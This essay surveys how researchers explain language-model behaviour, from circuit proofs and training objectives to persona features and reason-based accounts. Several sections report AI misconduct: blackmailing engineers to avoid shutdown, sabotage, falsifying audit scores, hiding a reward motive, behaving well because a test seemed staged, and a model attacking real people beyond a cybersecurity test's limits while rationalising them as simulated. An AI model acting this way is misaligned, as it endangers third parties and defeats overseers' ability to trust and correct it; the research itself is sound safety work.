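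In the proof, a neuron's weights are a mixture of waves of different frequencies. The neuron's contribution to the right answer's average lead is a sum with one term for each frequency. Each term is the product of three amplitudes, one each from the weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. A neuron therefore contributes more by concentrating its weights on one frequency. If it instead divides them equally between two, keeping their total size the same, each amplitude falls to about 0.71 of its former value. Each product falls to 0.71³, or about 0.35, of its former value, so the two together contribute only about 0.71 as much as the single frequency did.

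Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network that gets every sum right without using such simple waves, but its margin is smaller. When they trained networks of the kind the theorem covers by gradient descent, the margins approached the predicted maximum, and almost every neuron ended up with a single frequency.

The explanation passes Levine's test for these idealised networks because, given the assumptions, we cannot conceive of the network with the largest margin using neurons that mix frequencies. But the assumptions do not fit the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, which learned from only 30 per cent of the sums. With p = 113, the theorem predicts 56 frequencies, but the transformer used five. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect waves in that network, but it does not explain why the network uses so few frequencies.

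It also describes the best possible network, not the path gradient descent takes to it. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) offers a theory of that path for a two-layer network. The waves emerge one after another, each corresponding to a saddle, where the loss is momentarily flat. According to the paper, a precise explanation of how such features emerge in general is still an open problem.

### Predicting errors from the objective

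Researchers cannot give such proofs for large language models, but they can still reason from the objective to the behaviour. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word of Internet text should do better when the task is common, when the right answer is probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable. They expected this even for tasks with only one right answer, where probability should make no difference.

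The results for GPT-4 supported all three predictions:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable | Accuracy, less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The variant of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding text in a cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |

The ciphers shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the Internet as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. With a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The mistake is a fluent English sentence, as we might expect from a system trained to produce probable text.

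OpenAI's o1 allowed a further test, because OpenAI had also trained it by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found large improvements in a preview version, which formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as reliably as from the first (99.9 against 100 per cent). But its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable, and it tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

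McCoy and colleagues conclude that researchers must consider every objective used in training to explain a model's behavior. That is reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to refute than the 2023 predictions, because researchers can attribute the successes to training in reasoning and the remaining failures to next-word prediction.

GPT-4 and o1 are old models, and their scores don't show what current models can do. The studies show that a fact about training can predict which questions will cause trouble before anyone has looked inside the model, but they don't show how the errors come about. For o1, McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may favour probable wording as it writes, or lines of reasoning that lead to probable answers. To find out which, researchers would need evidence about the model's internal steps.

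### How insecure code produced a malicious model

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a behaviour that they first reported in February 2025 and that researchers have since studied from both sides. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it.

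As expected, the model now wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. But it also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate for GPT-4.1 was about 50 per cent. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code also makes newer models, such as Qwen3.5, less aligned.

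Betley and colleagues changed the training data to find the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned in this way. On the same tests, neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the misalignment depends on the intention the examples seem to show, and not on the code alone. Such comparisons intervene on training, much as activation patching intervenes on a forward pass, and they meet Woodward's requirement that an explanation show how the outcome would have differed if conditions had been different.

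They leave a puzzle, however. The examples contained no Nazis and no medical advice, so why did the change spread so far?

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the answer in the model's activations. The team, at OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and proceeded as follows:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad examples, and ranked the features by how much their activation had increased.
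2. They added each of 1,000 high-ranking features to the original model's activations to see which ones caused misbehaviour.
3. They kept the ten with the strongest effects and examined the texts on which each was most active.

The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", responded to the speech of morally questionable characters and to prompts that give a chatbot a role to play in order to get round its rules. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Its increase in activation also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison.

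Wang and colleagues also offer a plausible explanation for this finding. During pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text, it learns to represent many kinds of character. Fine-tuning then changes the weights in whatever way makes the bad examples more probable. Strengthening a malicious character does this, and because such a character is malicious about more than code, the model becomes so too.

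Neither half of the explanation would be enough alone. The experiments with different datasets show that insecure code caused the change, but not what changed inside the model. The feature shows what to suppress, but someone who found it in a finished model would not know whether it was so active because of an accident, a deliberate attack or something else. Finding it also required a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. The internal half also falls short of a full circuit account. Wang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how the features lead to particular behaviours, and that research on circuits may be needed.

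### Looking for the source in the data

If malicious characters come from pretraining, researchers should be able to find the texts they came from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried this with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers misaligned. In the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, adding one "harmful jailbreak persona" feature to an aligned version raised the share of misaligned answers to 62 per cent. In the other three models, the researchers also added features chosen at random, and these almost never caused misalignment.

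The researchers then searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the influential features. They found recurring stories of villains and domination, which fits Wang and colleagues' account. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same material did after a language model had rewritten it as instructions with responses. The content alone is therefore not enough, and the format or the machine-written phrasing must also matter. The web documents were only a substitute for the four models' pretraining data, which the developers do not disclose.

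Sometimes a reader might find nothing suspicious in the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They deleted every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. The explanation that the second model learned this from the numbers would be correct, but it would leave most people as puzzled as before.

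### Changing the training to change the behaviour

Developers can also test a training explanation by acting on it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did things like blackmailing engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible causes in Anthropic's Claude 4 models:

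- Safety training had encouraged the behaviour by accident.
- Other training, meant to make the models more capable, had generalised badly.
- Safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about how AIs behave.

The researchers now think that the gap in safety training was largely responsible. At the time, this training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, whereas the models in the scenarios could use software tools to act. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was continuing a dramatic story about some other AI, and that its safety training influenced it less. Training an earlier stage of the model on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even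 though the stories were not about blackmail.

The researchers then compared several kinds of extra training for Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
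| More of the same (about 85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas themselves (3 million tokens) | 1% |

The last result is the most striking because the advice differs so much from the tests. In the advice examples, the AI takes no action and only helps a user think through a problem. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without this step the rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with positive stories reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

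These results show that the content of training has a large effect on behaviour, even in situations unlike the training examples. They are weaker evidence about what originally caused the behaviour. Better safety training might reduce blackmail whatever had caused it, just as aspirin relieves headaches that have nothing to do with a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that misbehaviour continued to fall during reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if that stage of training had been the source. But they acknowledge that they lack complete mechanistic explanations for several findings, such as the finding that documents about the constitution work better than conversations with the same content.

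The "why" in their title refers to the reasons for good conduct given in the training examples. The experiments show that including these reasons changes what the model does, but not that the model then acts for those reasons.

### Towards a theory of learning

Much of this work proceeds by trial and error, so a general theory of how training shapes networks would make training explanations far stronger. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They point to exact mathematical solutions for how simplified networks train, useful approximations that treat networks as infinitely large, and simple laws that hold across many experiments. Researchers have also learned how to adjust settings such as the step size when a network grows, and found that very different networks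 often learn similar things. Simon and colleagues consider complexity the main obstacle, since nothing about the training process is hidden.

One of their examples concerns the step size in gradient descent. Imagine that the loss near its lowest point has the shape of a bowl, so that for a single weight w, measured from the bottom of the bowl,

loss = ½ × c × w²

where c is the curvature, or how steeply the sides rise. The slope is then c × w, and a step of gradient descent gives

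new w = w − step size × c × w = (1 − step size × c) × w

If the step size times c is more than 2, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further up the other side, so training should become unstable once the curvature exceeds 2 ÷ step size. In experiments where each step uses the whole dataset, the curvature typically rises to about this value and stays close to it. Theorists have worked out that training does not break down there because real loss surfaces are not perfect bowls, and the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

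This explains a fact about training well, but it is far from explaining a refusal. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to describe mostly broad statistics, such as how the loss falls as models grow, and nobody can yet derive even that relationship from first principles for realistic models. They also say learning mechanics would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Learning mechanics could help interpretability, for example by showing when to expect features to correspond to directions in the activations.

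A theory of learning would also have to explain why similar training setups can produce quite different networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which only the multiplier on a small network's output changed. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights moved a long way and lined up with the pattern in the data. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. The transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to add also learned different solutions. Explanations that mention only the objective and the data would not account for such differences.

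An explanation that included every setting and random starting value would no longer be short. The alternative is to explain only what networks with similar training have in common, which may be a lot. Simon and colleagues cite image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They also report that the internal representations of language models become more like those of vision models as performance improves, although the apparent similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

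In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well with less general misbehaviour, but found no strong example. They could, however, use a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The result of fine-tuning depends on the starting model as well as the new data, so the explanation has to include something about the network's internal state before fine-tuning.

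### What a model's history leaves open

A correct account of where a behaviour came from can still be a poor guide to what the model will do today. A GPT-4o model had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues then trained it on 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to almost zero. Someone who knew this history might conclude that the problem was gone.

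Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give a reason to doubt such conclusions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned. The rate was 22 per cent when they told it to write its answers as Python strings, which made the prompts look more like the insecure code examples. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation could also remain misaligned on prompts with such cues.

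In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained the model on recipes, 20 per cent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The researchers also qualified one of the earlier comparisons. GPT-4.1 does become misaligned after training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, provided the test questions contain cues from the training examples.

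The researchers knew which cues to try because they had made the training data themselves. A model's history can therefore suggest where to look for problems, but only tests of the current model can show whether they are there. Internal measurements can help. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still passed all their behavioural tests. The feature's activity may have reflected a tendency that those tests did not bring out.

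Sometimes a model's training history is a better warning of misbehavior than its test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both blackmailed at a rate of about zero in Anthropic's tests. But Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios that closely resembled the tests, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

Training history could also mislead developers about why the model refuses to enlarge a photograph. Even if early training taught it to associate "blow up" with explosives, later training might have weakened that association, and the refusal might now depend on something else, such as a rule about pictures of people. Developers could identify the current cause only by intervening on the current model.

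## The view that the answer lies in the model's reasons

Suppose developers confirm that the explosives feature still causes the refusal. The woman with the photograph could accept this, along with the history of how training produced the feature, and still want to know what the chatbot thought she was asking for. People who ask why someone acted often want to know what that person believed and was trying to do. If a driver brakes suddenly, her passenger wants to hear that she saw a child and was trying not to hit it, rather than that her leg muscles contracted or that an instructor once taught her to brake, though both are true.

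The answer also affects what developers should do next. Anthropic points out, in an Alignment Science Blog review of misconduct by AI models, that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and acts anyway. Better information might be enough to correct the first model, but probably not the second.

Circuit accounts and training explanations don't describe what the model believed. To get from "the explosives feature was active" to "the model believed that she was asking about explosives", we need a view of what makes an internal state a belief and of how beliefs explain actions.

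### Reasons as causes

*Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), by the philosopher Donald Davidson, gives the best-known account of how reasons explain actions. On this account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards some kind of action, and a belief that a particular action is of that kind. For example, a man opens a window because he wants fresh air and believes opening it will let some in. Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, thought that such a reason shows the point of an action without causing it.

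Davidson replied that this leaves the word "because" unexplained. Suppose the man also wants to hear the band playing in the street. He then has two reasons to open the window, but he may have acted on only one. Davidson argued that the reason he acted on is the one that caused him to open the window.

Davidson also held that one event can have both a psychological and a physical description. An explanation that cites reasons and one that cites circuits could therefore describe the same cause. If a chatbot has reasons at all, interventions could help show which one it acted on, for instance whether it refused because of a rule about explosives or a rule about pictures of people.

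But a belief and a desire can cause an action without being the reason for it. In a later example of Davidson's, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows he could let go. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire cause the fall, but he does not drop the man on purpose. To be the reason for an action, a belief and a desire have to cause it in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what that way is.

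### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett started from prediction instead. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways to predict what a system will do. We can use physics, assume that the system will work as designed, or treat it as a rational agent, which he calls taking the intentional stance. To do this, we work out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever serves those aims. Someone who knows nothing about a chess computer's code can still expect it to capture an undefended queen.

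For Dennett, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations. A language model might have beliefs in this sense. But different aims can lead to the same predictions. A model that behaves well in every safety test may be trying to avoid harm, or it may be trying to pass tests. Observing it outside tests could show which, but researchers would have to find situations that it did not take for tests. Evidence from inside the model could help distinguish the two aims.

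### Reading beliefs and goals from a network

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes to look for that evidence systematically. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that researchers should interpret models in terms of propositional attitudes. These are states such as believing, wanting or intending, each directed at a proposition. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is raining", which someone can believe, hope for or suppose for the sake of argument.

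Features usually correspond to concepts, which carry less information than complete propositions. If the features for "explosives" and "request" are both active, the model may be representing that the request concerns explosives or that it does not. Even a complete proposition would not be enough to identify the model's reasons. A model that represents the outbreak of a war could believe that the war has started or have the war as a goal, and developers would want to know which.

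Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that records a model's most important attitudes as it runs. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A more ambitious version, "reason logging", would also record which earlier attitudes contributed to each later one. Such a log would come close to providing the kind of explanation Davidson described.

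Chalmers expects the work to take decades, and the largest obstacle is the lack of a complete theory of which physical or computational states count as which attitudes. Most existing theories rely on the information a state carries or on how the system uses it, and Harding's conditions for representing French are an example. Neither seems to be enough alone, because information works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use is often consistent with several interpretations.

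Current methods also have problems. In one study, researchers edited a language model so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and even included advice to fly there to see it. But other researchers found that such edits are fragile. Given the words "Rome has a tower called", the edited model does not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", although we would expect it to if it believed the tower was there.

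Probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a fact in a model's activations, did better on the board game Othello. They identified which squares held black or white pieces, and when researchers changed the relevant activations, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board. But to train a probe, researchers must already know whether each proposition is true. That is easy for a game board and much harder for ordinary life, and it is not obvious how to extend the method to goals. A model's written reasoning, by contrast, comes in whole sentences and may mention goals, but it is often an inaccurate or incomplete record of the internal process.

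Some philosophers would object earlier, arguing that a system without a mind cannot believe or want anything. Chalmers suggests avoiding this dispute by defining broader "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind. A thermostat represents the temperature of a room and has a target temperature, whether or not it believes or wants anything. Defining attitudes this way lets the research go ahead, but an explanation in these terms may offer less than the woman with the photograph asked for.

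### "I carried the one"

Asking a model for its reasons is the simplest way to learn them, but it is risky, as a case from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, shows. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the one, then add the tens.

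An attribution graph of the calculation showed two paths working side by side, neither of which carried a one. One used the approximate size of the two numbers to estimate the sum at somewhere near 92. The other used only the last digits and worked like an entry in a memorised addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the paths determine the answer. For example, if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the only possible answer ending in 5 is 95.

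The researchers suggest that the model learned to describe arithmetic from text in which people explain their working, but had to develop its own method of doing the sums. If so, different processes produced the answer and the description.

The circuit account therefore corrects the model's description of its method, but it does not show that the model was wrong about its reason. A fielder running to catch a ball may not know how her brain predicts where it will land, and may give a false account of this when asked. She can still be right that she ran because she wanted to catch it. Similarly, "it answered 95 because the user wanted the sum and 95 is the sum" could be true of the model whatever method it uses to add.

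The account also leaves open whether the model believed its own description and was mistaken, or represented the real method and described another one anyway, which would be closer to a lie. To find out, researchers would have to study the activations that produced the description, and the graph for the sum does not cover those.

### Turning activations into sentences

A method from 2026 produces sentences that often sound like reports of beliefs and aims. It comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. Training repeats these steps:

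1. Take the activations at one layer and one position in a text.
2. The first model, the verbaliser, receives them and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original activations.
4. Training adjusts both models to make the reconstruction more accurate.

The researchers measure success as

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

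A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 is perfect. The tested versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

One of their cases resembles the example of adding 36 and 59. Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a software tool for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement, which might look like deliberate concealment. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model wrote the number, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy there and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph confirmed that the model had worked out its answer early and relied on it. A feature for numbers ending in 91,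 active since the model had read the question, outweighed one for the tool's 92. The graph did not test the interpretation about deception in the same way.

In another experiment, a user asked for a random odd number, while the developer's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions clearly did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at a single token. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and this edit had a larger effect than a random one. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the effect seems to have depended on what the model represented about the reward. However, the original behaviour depended on small details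 of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Nobody can directly check what a model believes, so the researchers also tested whether the descriptions change when a belief should change. They counted how often descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. The rate was higher in tests than in ordinary use. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a direction associated with testing and fell when they pushed them away from it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in every test, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance. In seven tests, the rate was above the 4 per cent found in ordinary coding sessions, even though the model never wrote that it thought it was being tested.

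These checks support comparisons between situations, but they do not show that a score of 20 per cent means the model is 20 per cent sure. In a blackmail test, the method detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

The descriptions also contain many false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text had not mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could check only claims about the text. They had no similar way to find the error rate for claims about what the model thinks, which an explanation by reasons needs.

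The verbaliser is itself a large language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activations do not contain. Its descriptions may also sound like a train of thought partly because of the examples it was trained on. To give both models a usable starting point, the researchers trained them on summaries for which Claude had imagined what a language model must be "thinking about" as it read a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

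### Words the model could say

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a different method that does not need a second model to write descriptions. For every word in the vocabulary, the researchers compute the pattern of activations that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. They can then list the words whose patterns are active at any moment, including words that the model never writes. They call the set of patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, which measures how small changes in one set of numbers affect another.

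The study's name refers to a neuroscientific theory that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared "workspace" that many parts of the brain can read. To test whether the J-space has a similar role, the researchers swapped its contents. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" becomes active before it answers 8. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

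When researchers removed the most active J-space patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning dropped to almost zero. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

This suggests where in a model to look for its reasons. When a model is given a Spanish passage, naming a Spanish-speaking author depends on the pattern for "Spanish" in the J-space, but continuing the passage in Spanish does not. Anthropic compares this with the difference between deliberate and automatic behaviour in people. Explanations that cite reasons may suit behaviour that depends on the J-space much better than behaviour that doesn't, for which the only explanation might be in terms of circuits or training.

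The most relevant experiment used a fictional scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did so, but "fake" and "fictional" were active in its J-space before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, it sometimes resorted to blackmail. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising that the situation was staged, which nobody could have learned from its answers alone.

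A list of words leaves much to interpretation, however. During an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a file of scores while "manipulation" was active. The word might reflect the model's aim, or only its recognition of what it was doing. When Anthropic told Claude not to think about something, the pattern for it became more active than when it wasn't mentioned. An active word is therefore weak evidence that the model wants or intends what the word names, which is Chalmers's point about concepts and propositions. The method also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and nobody yet knows what determines which of them enter the J-space.

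### An investigation into a model's reasons

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, urgently needed to understand a model's reasons. During a test of cybersecurity skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people unconnected with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given it access to the internet, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

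In the most serious run, the model had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. This suggests a simple explanation based on the model's reasons: it wanted to complete the task and believed that nobody real would suffer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI by varying what the model knew, as reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue, in a simulation that could harm nobody, or asked it about the situation.

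After about four additions, the model's output stated more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. But its behaviour did not change, and it continued the attack in every run even with all 16 additions. If its decision had depended on believing that the target was simulated, this evidence should have changed what it did.

The researchers then added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. This prohibition had a large effect on the model's behavior, while facts about who would suffer had no visible effect. Perhaps the model was guided mainly by its interpretation of what the task permitted, or perhaps the prohibition worked better only because it was harder to overlook.

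Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how the model came to think that its targets were not real. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. For instance, the model found instructions for an AI coding assistant among a person's files and concluded that the person was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 relied on invalid arguments more than any other model they tested. All the errors they found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated.

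They see this as evidence for "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on. If they are right, the stated belief is an excuse and not the model's reason. But one-sided errors could also come from a general tendency to suspect a simulation, which a model might have acquired in training. It would help to know whether the errors become less common when the model has nothing to justify.

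All these findings come from the model's actions, answers and written reasoning, not its activations, so they don't show what it represented about its targets while it was attacking them. Chalmers distinguishes active beliefs from those that a system merely has available, as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. A direct question might activate information that had no influence during the task, in which case the model failed to apply what it knew. If the information was active all along, the model knew and went ahead. Researchers could look for this information with the methods Anthropic used in the blackmail scenario, then suppress any patterns for "simulated" to see whether the attack stopped. This is harder for long tasks because running a natural language autoencoder on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

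The evidence about what models believe also depended on how the researchers asked. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the actions of just three models clearly conflicted with their answers.

The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected more often that its alignment was being tested, so its restraint may not carry over to other situations. They could not say why Mythos 5 acted against its own answers. Its alignment training may have affected its answers to questions more than its conduct in long, difficult tasks, but they would need detailed information about that training to find out, so the search for the model's reasons leads back to how it was trained.

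### Are reasons only a convenient description?

A sceptic could say that the circuits produce all of a model's behaviour and that "belief" and "aim" are convenient shorthand for them. In principle, someone could predict everything a model does without using either word. Chalmers accepts this but replies that such predictions would be very hard for people to follow, would miss general patterns, and would not explain why the system acted. The last reply will not persuade anyone who doubts that a model has reasons.

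A better reply is that a reason explanation can turn out to be false. It should predict what the model will do in new situations, as Dennett's view requires, and the states it mentions should correspond to something inside the model that causes the behaviour, as Davidson's requires. A shorthand that meets both conditions provides information about the model that a list of its past behaviour does not.

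The simplest explanation of Mythos 5's conduct failed the first condition, because the model carried on when the evidence for its supposed belief was gone. The explanation that Opus 4.6 chose even numbers for the reward did better, because it implied that the model would choose differently if it represented even numbers as penalised, and the model did so when its internal representation was changed in that way.

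The blackmail experiment is less conclusive. Suppressing the "fake" and "fictional" patterns changed the model's behaviour, so whatever they represent was among the causes. The model may have recognised a test and behaved well in order to pass it, or it may have learned to respond cautiously to anything that resembles an invented scenario, without trying to pass. The second possibility is a little like the climber's loosened grip, because the state affects what happens without being a reason for it. To separate the two, researchers could tell the model that it must do something else to pass, and see whether it does.

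A similar test would work for the photograph request. If the chatbot refused because it took the request to be about explosives, it should mention explosives when the woman asks it to restate her request, and it should help once she explains that she wants an enlargement. If it restates the request correctly and still refuses, it probably had no such belief, and the words "blow up" may have triggered the refusal by themselves.

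## How much behaviour present circuit accounts settle, and whether they are unique

An explanation of the refusal, whether it cites circuits or reasons, is only as good as the description of the network it relies on. Researchers can prove much of what their description of a network that adds numbers implies, but for language models they mostly rely on measurements, such as how much of a behaviour remains when they leave only the circuit running. These measurements show how far real accounts are from passing Levine's test. They also don't establish that an account is unique, because two different circuits can score equally well.

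### A circuit that finds the right name

The best-known circuit in a language model dates from 2022. Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI, completes sentences like "After Priya and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to". The model prefers "Priya" to "Tom" in more than 99 per cent of such sentences. The researchers traced this to 26 of its 144 attention heads. In outline, the heads do the following:

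1. Several heads detect that "Tom" has already appeared.
2. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "Tom".
3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and raise its score.

Two more groups complicate this account. "Negative" name movers lower the score of the right name. "Backup" name movers have little effect until researchers switch off the ordinary ones, and then they produce much of the same effect.

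To measure faithfulness, the researchers kept the circuit and replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences about other people. They then compared the margin by which the right name beat the repeated one:

faithfulness = margin with the circuit alone ÷ margin of the whole model = 3.10 ÷ 3.56 ≈ 87%

"Priya" is about 35 times as likely as "Tom" at a margin of 3.56, and about 22 times as likely at a margin of 3.10. The circuit clearly accounts for most of what attention heads contribute to this task.

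Still, someone who knew only what the 26 heads do could not rule out the model answering "Tom". The 87 per cent is an average over many sentences, and in a particular sentence the other heads might push the model towards "Tom" much more strongly than usual. Replacing their outputs with averages hides that possibility. The researchers also left all the multilayer perceptrons running, so the circuit relied partly on components that the account does not describe.

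A faithfulness score can also miss components that matter only when something else fails, as the backup heads do. The 2022 study therefore included a stricter measure, completeness. If a circuit contains everything relevant, removing any set of heads K from it should have the same effect as removing K from the whole model:

incompleteness for K = | margin of the circuit without K − margin of the model without K |

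This difference should be close to zero for every set K. It was small for many sets, but the researchers found large differences when they searched for the sets that maximised it. The circuit therefore lacked something that affects the answer in some conditions.

Later work also found gaps in the algorithm. Jatin Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which both names appear twice. An algorithm that avoids the repeated name should fail on these, but the model still did well, using the same heads. The published description identified the heads correctly but left out some of what they can do.

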